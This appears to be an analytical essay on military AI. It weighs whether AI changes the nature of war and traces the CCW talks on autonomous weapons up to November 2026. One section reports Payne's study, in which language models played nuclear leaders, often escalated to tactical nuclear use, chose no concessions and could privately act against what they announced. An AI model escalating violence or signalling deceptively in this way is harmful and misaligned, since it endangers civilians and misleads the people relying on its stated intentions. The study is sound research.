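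The last argument for continuity is that humans still decide to use force. Software collects, interprets and ranks information, but a person formally approves the strike, and no software takes part in the political choice to go to war.

Other writers in Ifri's journal take similar positions. The military historian Hew Strachan argues that technology has changed how armies fight without overturning the principles of war. But *War and Technology* (Strachan, 2026) allows for three possible exceptions: the use of tactical nuclear weapons, software that coordinates operations on land, at sea, in the air and elsewhere, and the prospect of general AI. Noël made a similar exception for strong AI in 2018.

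According to Politique étrangère's *Sommaire* (2026), Louis Gautier calls AI a revolution in military affairs and wants France to reform its doctrine and forces accordingly. His view need not contradict Clausewitz, because such a revolution changes how armies fight but can leave the nature of war unchanged.

### Less time and less understanding

De Roucy-Rochegonde replies that the case for continuity treats technology as neutral, a better means to the same end. She thinks tools also change their users' aims and abilities. Technology firms and armed groups have become new actors in war, but she focuses mostly on what happens to the soldier.

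She argues first that AI speeds up operations and produces more data than anyone can absorb, so operators have to decide faster about things they understand less well. Her main example is the American and Israeli campaign against Iran in February and March 2026. She writes that forces using the Maven Smart System struck more than 900 targets in twelve hours, but gives no source for the figure.

Nine hundred targets in twelve hours is an average of one every 48 seconds. That average doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing a target, because many people work in parallel. If thirty teams shared the work equally, each would have had 24 minutes per target. Planners could also have studied many of the targets weeks earlier. Judging whether the reviews were hasty would require knowing how many people carried them out and when they started.

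The lack of time is harder to overcome because operators know what kinds of intelligence the software uses, such as satellite images and intercepted calls, but not which items led it to a particular target. De Roucy-Rochegonde calls this a "black box" and repeats a point from her 2022 paper, that even a model's designers struggle to explain its results. The two problems are separate, because an army can show officers the intercepted call or photograph and require them to look at it even if nobody can explain the model's calculations. According to Abraham, the Israeli army did not require this in Gaza.

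She next argues that automation bias leaves the human in the loop with little more than a veto, because people who believe that a machine has processed far more data than they could tend to confirm its conclusions. Over time, they may also lose the skill to use that veto well. She cites research on "cognitive offloading", which finds that people's abilities weaken when they hand tasks to a machine. Regular users of satellite navigation, for example, make less use of the hippocampus, the part of the brain that handles spatial memory. The effect is plausible for soldiers, but she cites no study of military operators.

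### The school at Minab

On the first day of the campaign, a strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed 168 people, most of them schoolgirls. De Roucy-Rochegonde reports that Amnesty International called the strike illegal and blamed outdated intelligence, and that no AI program had identified the intelligence as outdated. She takes this to show that people can trust a machine instead of checking the facts.

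The evidence does not show that over-trust in AI caused the mistake. An officer working from an old map can make the same one without any software. To blame over-trust, investigators would have to show that a program recommended the school as a target or confirmed the old information, and that someone accepted this without a check they would otherwise have made. Her account establishes neither, but it does show that having advanced AI did not prevent a very basic error, which is a good reason to doubt promises of cleaner war.

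She also uses Minab to illustrate the responsibility gap. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that autonomous systems can cause harm for which no one can be held fully responsible. De Roucy-Rochegonde asks whether responsibility for the strike on the school should lie with the operator who authorised it, the algorithm that proposed it, the engineer who trained the model, or the supplier of the outdated data. She answers that the only "agent" that selected the target cannot be put on trial.

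This assumes that software selected the school, which again needs proof. Her own list also begins with a person who authorised the strike. International humanitarian law already requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. It may be unfair to put all the blame on an operator who had only seconds and could not see the underlying data, but then the commanders who designed the procedure have to answer for it. Dividing blame among several people is difficult, but it is a different problem from having nobody to blame. Sparrow's argument applies much better to a weapon that chooses its own targets.

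### Combat without shared risk

Her ethical argument concerns the soldier's licence to kill, which she writes has traditionally rested on the fact that everyone in combat risks death. She cites Albert Camus's view that only someone prepared to die may kill. A soldier who faces a robot does not share that risk with the opponent. Armies might also lose the courage and loyalty that hold them together, since machines need neither.

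She also cites research on distance. The American writer Dave Grossman argues that people kill more readily from further away. Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with automated systems, describes a "moral buffer" that makes a death seem less real to someone who acts through a machine.

Much of this literature is about drones that people fly by remote control, so the moral distance it describes predates AI. Autonomy could add to that distance, because a machine might decide whom to attack without anyone feeling responsible for the death. But the wars she discusses still involve shared risk, and she describes the Ukrainian front as a place where drones threaten every human being. The campaign against Iran fits her argument better, although air forces were bombing enemies who could barely shoot back long before they had AI.

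### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

None of these wars has been fought between two powers with equally good AI. De Roucy-Rochegonde imagines that such a war would move at machine speed. One side's system would detect a threat and respond, and the other's would treat the response as a new threat. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev had days to write to each other and back down. Their successors might have minutes or seconds, and a side that stopped to consult a human would be at a disadvantage.

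She argues that this is no longer pure speculation and cites an experiment by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that it was unintended.

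De Roucy-Rochegonde reports that 95% of the games included the use of tactical nuclear weapons. In his overview of the results, Payne gives 95% as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts and threats. For tactical use he gives a figure for each model:

| Model | Games with nuclear signalling | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
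| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 14% |

Her figure could still be right, because a game counts if either side uses a weapon, and the shares in the table are consistent with that happening in 20 of the 21 games. Her other main figure matches the paper more directly. Opponents de-escalated 18% of the time after an action at or above the level of tactical nuclear use. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

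The design of the games somewhat increased escalation. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, and both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars happened because an accident escalated a less severe, though already extreme, choice. The scenarios included struggles for a regime's survival and fears of a first strike, and Payne gave one of the two states a risk-tolerant leader. No humans played the same games, so the results cannot show that people would have been more restrained. But Payne cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

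Payne's findings only partly support De Roucy-Rochegonde's further claim that the models treated nuclear weapons as one more instrument, without any thought for a moral threshold. Payne finds that the nuclear taboo failed to hold the models back. But he also reports that all three treated the step from conventional to nuclear weapons as different in kind, and that GPT-5.2's reasoning showed a persistent concern with ethics, even when it was about to strike.

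The experiment has a more basic limit as a test of her scenario, because it did not measure speed. The models had a full round of reflection before each move, and they escalated anyway. Payne did find that deadlines matter. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of those with a fixed last turn, though he could not fully separate the effect of each deadline from the rest of its scenario. The result is still a warning to any army that tests a model under calm conditions and then relies on it in a crisis. It is much weaker evidence about whether machines would draw unwilling leaders into war, since the models were the leaders in these games.

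### Whether changing the fighter changes war

De Roucy-Rochegonde starts from Clausewitz's view that war is an act of human will. She concludes that AI changes the nature of war because it changes the people who wage it. In her account, their judgement weakens as their power grows, and their will is reduced to approving what a system proposes.

But fighters have changed many times before. The French Revolution's mass conscription put citizens into armies on an unprecedented scale, and her article lists it among the upheavals that, according to defenders of continuity, did not change war's nature. She would have to show that AI removes something essential to war as Clausewitz defined it.

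AI could change war's nature by replacing the commander's free judgement. If generals merely approved plans that software had drawn up, one of the three parts of Clausewitz's trinity would be gone. But her evidence is about officers who approve individual targets, and it doesn't show that generals have stopped planning campaigns. AI could also remove war's political purpose. If a war between two automated arsenals escalated before any leader could intervene, it might no longer serve a policy, which would change war's nature even by Clausewitz's standard. That has not happened yet. In Gaza and Iran, governments decided to fight and chose what to fight for. Friction also remains, and the Minab strike is a terrible example of it.

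She mentions a stronger argument near the start of the article but does not develop it. In 1970 the philosopher Hannah Arendt warned that an army of robots could let one man destroy anyone he liked at the push of a button. Rulers have always needed other people to fight for them, and those people can refuse. An army that cannot refuse would change the relation between violence and political power, regardless of how AI affected the minds of the remaining soldiers. Such an army is still a long way off. In 2024 General Mark Milley, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted that robots would make up 25 to 30% of American forces by 2039, so most of those forces would still be people who can refuse.

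## Whether new international rules should restrict autonomous weapons

Governments have met in Geneva since 2014 to discuss whether weapons that attack without human approval need their own rules. Most now want a binding treaty, but they don't have one, largely because the talks take place under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where any of the 128 member states can block a decision. In November 2026 Russia refused to let negotiations begin, and the conference settled for two more years of talks with no agreed legal result.

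### How the CCW makes decisions

The CCW dates from 1980 and is a framework for separate protocols. It has five, each covering one category of weapon, such as blinding lasers or the unexploded munitions left after a war. A protocol on autonomous weapons would be the sixth, as Magnus Løvold notes in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). He writes for a newsletter of Lex International, an advocacy group that wanted a stronger outcome in Geneva, so his judgments call for more caution than the drafts he quotes.

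The CCW's members decide only by consensus. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) cites Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus there has shifted "from an aspiration to a requirement". In the week before the November conference, two annual CCW meetings ended without adopting an agenda. Russia would accept an agenda only if the EU and other observers spoke at the end of the day and avoided politics. The EU had often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine.

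A serious argument for consensus is that rules accepted by the main military powers will restrain the weapons those powers own, while a majority could adopt rules that bind only states without such weapons. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers succeeded in this way, because the United States, Russia and China all joined it. But armies had little need for blinding lasers, and they expect a great deal from autonomy. The most recent protocol adopted by consensus, on clearing unexploded munitions, dates from 2003.

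### The talks from 2014 to 2026

France organised the first informal meeting in May 2014, where 24 national delegations gave their views, according to Jeangène Vilmer's *Terminator Ethics* (2014). A formal group of government experts replaced the informal meetings in 2017. By late 2018, 26 states had called for a ban, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Pourquoi la France doit s'opposer au développement des robots tueurs* (2018). In 2019, the CCW's members endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles.

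Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) can launch new negotiations at a review conference held about every five years. The December 2021 conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Bannenberg (2022), in *Encadrement des robots tueurs*, called the conference a failure and asked whether states should negotiate outside the CCW.

In 2023 members asked the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This let the experts draft rules without settling the main dispute, which was whether the rules would be binding. The Dutch chair circulated successive versions of a text. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 states said in September 2025 that the text was good enough to begin negotiations, and that 76 had said so a year later.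 Seventy of the 76 were CCW members, a majority of the convention's parties.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after American and Russian delegates deleted or weakened several widely supported provisions. Human Rights Watch complained in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report understated the group's progress, but accepted it as a sufficient basis for negotiations.

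### The case for a binding treaty

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) starts from the fact that humanitarian law places duties on people. A commander has to judge whether a target is military and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Someone who launches a weapon that picks its own target may not know what it will hit, or exactly when and where, and so cannot make those judgements about the actual attack.

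The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can predict. It would limit where and when armies may use other autonomous weapons, and against what targets. These rules would outlaw an automated turret that shoots intruders but still allow a ship's automated defence against missiles.

Supporters also argue that time is short. Human Rights Watch warned in *Un traité mondial est nécessaire pour combattre la menace des armes autonomes* (2026) that civilians would be dangerously exposed to fast-moving military technology if the conference failed to act. Campaigners point to reports of civilian deaths from autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Once armies have trained with a weapon and planned around it, they are much less likely to give it up.

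Many supporters of new rules also hold that a machine should never decide to kill a person. In the French text of *Terminator Ethics* (2014), Jeangène Vilmer asked whether those who oppose autonomous weapons on principle would still object if the robots fired rubber bullets, as riot police might one day want. Rubber bullets would not remove an objection to letting a machine choose whom to attack. But if the objection is to civilian deaths, a machine that killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do would be an improvement. A treaty that bans targeting people makes most sense if the objection is to machines choosing whom to attack, because that objection applies however accurate the weapon becomes. Concern about civilian deaths instead supports a treaty with tests and limits that could loosen as the technology improves.

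Opinion polls show support for a treaty, but they do not help with this choice, because people can agree to "control" AI weapons without agreeing on what to prohibit. In October 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, published a survey in which 94% of British respondents supported an international treaty to control AI weapons. Support was similarly strong in France and Germany.

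### The two-tier approach

France, Germany and five other European states took an intermediate position in a 2022 working paper. They proposed that states outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. States would regulate all other weapons with autonomous functions, keeping appropriate human control over them and reducing risks through measures such as testing and training.

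The best argument for this approach is that states that intend to use autonomy in weapons could agree to it. A state whose army needs drones to keep working under jamming will not sign a general ban, but it might accept rules about how long such a drone can search for targets and who is responsible for it. The approach is also consistent with how humanitarian law has developed. In *Ethique et diplomatie des armes autonomes* (2022), Jeangène Vilmer notes that states have banned some weapons, including chemical weapons and cluster munitions, and allowed others, because weapons differ in how badly they violate principles such as the distinction between civilians and combatants.

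The upper tier of a two-tier treaty may prohibit very little. A weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law is already illegal to use, and no army says it wants the SALAs that France would forbid. So most of the treaty's value would come from its regulations.

The ICRC's proposal also combines bans with regulation, so the dispute is over which weapons to ban. For example, the ICRC would prohibit an accurate and predictable drone that hunts enemy soldiers within a fixed area and time, because it targets people. France could treat the same drone as a SALIA, a weapon under human command, and regulate it.

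### The case for existing law

The United States and Russia both say that existing law is adequate, for somewhat different reasons, and both prefer voluntary guidelines. The United States largely favours letting each state impose its own controls in line with humanitarian law. It has argued for years that autonomy can make attacks more precise, in which case a treaty that stigmatised the technology could lead to more civilian deaths. Russia emphasises sovereignty. It wants each state to choose its own form of human control, and it has dismissed terms such as "meaningful human control" as political rather than legal.

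The best argument against new rules is that the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants, keep harm proportionate and take precautions apply to every weapon, including those not yet invented. A treaty written around the technology of 2026 could soon be obsolete or restrict defensive systems that navies have used for decades.

Experience with other weapons weakens this view. The same general duties applied to anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, but many states still decided that they needed separate conventions to stop using them. General duties also leave each government to judge its own weapons, and governments rarely publish their legal reviews.

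Jeangène Vilmer, who served in the French delegation from 2014 to 2016, expected an outcome close to the American preference. In *Diplomatie des armes autonomes* (2016), he wrote that a ban was unlikely but that a code of good practice would emerge. Ten years later he looks largely right, since there is still no ban and the guiding principles of 2019 were a thin version of such a code.

De Roucy-Rochegonde has moved further towards regulation than he did. The rules she and Férey called for in 2024 would also cover target-finding software, which the talks in Geneva barely address.

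### The conference of November 2026

Two mandates had been proposed before the conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 30 days over two years and a draft by 2028.

On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW to advance to negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. The resolution referred only to "an instrument", so a state could vote for it without wanting a binding treaty. By the middle of the conference, 98 states had backed a binding one, according to Stop Killer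 Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

The conference opened on 16 November with another Russian objection to the observers, which forced delegates to carry on informally. Once they reached the mandate itself, its wording grew weaker with almost every draft. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, recorded the changes:

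| Time | What states would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Either "negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a protocol, an instrument or several instruments |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
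| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed in the last hour and a half. Delegates said in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

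Løvold blames the United States as well as Russia. Diplomats who spoke to The Guardian accused Russia of filibustering in bad faith but said that the Americans had looked for a consensus, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the newspaper's report, *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The American position was still far from the majority's. The United States had proposed taking five years to sort out a mandate, while Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties against cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, said that states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months.

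The result is weak but has some substance. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), states are to develop a possible accord by 2028. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" while conceding that the glass might be half empty. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said in Le Quotidien's *Un accord vers un possible encadrement international sur les «robots tueurs»* (2026) that the coming talks must specify which weapons humanitarian law can prohibit and which it only allows states to regulate. This is the two-tier approach in outline, although the mandate no longer mentions prohibitions. The instrument could be a protocol, a set of guidelines or a mixture, and Russia or the United States can block any version it dislikes.

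### What France did

Just before the conference, Ifri's *« Robots tueurs »* (2026) examined the balance of forces, the possible scenarios and France's room for manoeuvre. It presented the decision as whether to open negotiations on a multilateral instrument, but the delegates did not decide either way.

Reports differ on France's own position. France and Germany were among 50 states that called for a strict negotiating mandate on 22 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which draws on The Guardian. After the conference, The Guardian listed both countries among those that had resisted a new law and advocated a non-binding agreement, but the same article described European and NATO states as supporting a new protocol or willing to accept one.

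France may have wanted negotiations to begin without insisting on a binding text, or it may have backed down during the final night with the rest of the majority. The newspaper may also have grouped France too loosely with Britain, which had not joined the October appeal. In any case, France did not block the weaker mandate.

Some French deputies want their government to go further, and in May 2026 they tabled a resolution in favour of a binding treaty and a common European position. The parliamentary report on the resolution, quoted in Vie publique's *Systèmes d'armes autonomes* (2026), describes an autonomous system as one that can decide how it acts, or even set its own mission and depart from the original intention. That description is close to the official definition of a SALA, so even a binding treaty that used it would prohibit very little.

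### Whether states can agree on a definition

In September 2026 the experts agreed to describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

This wording is much closer to the ICRC's definition than to the French one. It seems to cover a drone that fires at rocket launchers in its assigned area without further approval. France could join the consensus because describing a weapon does not prohibit it. The wording leaves out a robot that fires rubber bullets, which would disappoint anyone who objects to autonomous weapons on principle.

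In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari finds further gaps in the draft definition. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which excluded equipment that a weapon can fire without, such as a military weather station that helps a missile battery. The chair said the new phrase, "operating together", means the same. Sari doubts this, because in a modern network one sensor may find the target in one attack and a different sensor in the next, so nobody can list in advance what belongs to the weapon. Equipment that is not itself a weapon might then need the legal review that Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons.

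The agreement therefore removes one excuse for delay, but states can share a definition and still disagree about which of the weapons it covers should be illegal. China's position in 2018 shows how widely states can differ. It backed a ban on using these weapons but described them as machines that nobody can switch off and that evolve beyond human expectations, a category even narrower than the French SALA.

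### Whether anyone could verify compliance

Autonomy is much harder to inspect than missile launchers, which inspectors can count, or chemical plants, where they can take samples. The same drone can wait for permission or fire by itself, depending on its software, and an army can change the software after the inspectors have left. Reading the code would reveal military secrets, and it might not show whether the drone would fire by itself, since engineers cannot fully explain how a deep-learning program will behave.

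Battlefield evidence is also poor. A strike leaves the same wreckage whether or not a person ordered it, and nobody has shown publicly which was the case in the reported Kargu-2 attack in Libya.

As a partial solution, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in 2013 that armies keep sealed, tamper-proof records of who authorised each attack and on what information, and open them if another state challenged a strike. Such records could support a rule that a person must approve each target. They would be less useful for checking what a weapon can do, and a government that meant to cheat could leave some attacks unrecorded.

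Verification is desirable, but arms treaties can exist without it. Neither the CCW's ban on blinding lasers nor the Biological Weapons Convention has inspectors, and the Soviet Union violated the latter for years with a huge secret programme. Cheating is most tempting when a forbidden weapon offers a real advantage, as an autonomous drone that resists jamming does. A treaty without verification would still let governments and courts judge the cases that come to light, but no army could safely assume that its enemy was complying.

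### Whether a treaty would help without the major powers

If the CCW cannot produce a treaty, willing states can negotiate one elsewhere, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Grete Herlofson, who heads the Norwegian Red Cross, has urged Norway and others to prepare such a process for autonomous weapons.

The mine treaty is the best available evidence on what this could achieve. The ban held up well among states that felt safe, but much less well among those near an enemy that had never accepted it. More than 160 states joined, though the United States, Russia and China stayed out. The treaty still influenced American policy, with Presidents Obama and Biden largely limiting the use of these mines to the Korean peninsula. But in 2024 the United States supplied some to Ukraine, where Russia had laid mines on a vast scale. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the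 three Baltic states announced that they were leaving the treaty because of the Russian threat.

Autonomous weapons would probably put more strain on a treaty than mines did, because their military value is rising. Turkey, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States were reportedly among the countries that resisted a binding law in November, and several of them make or export such weapons. China, Iran and Ukraine said they supported a new protocol or would accept one. Ukraine's position is surprising given how heavily it depends on drones, but it risks little by favouring a protocol that Russia is certain to block.

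Members of a treaty joined only by willing states could refuse to export autonomous weapons or their components, and companies and engineers would have a legal reason to decline to work on them. The treaty would also create a standard for judging states that stayed outside. What France had to give up would depend on the text. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would require France to give up weapons that its doctrine allows, while Russia kept them.
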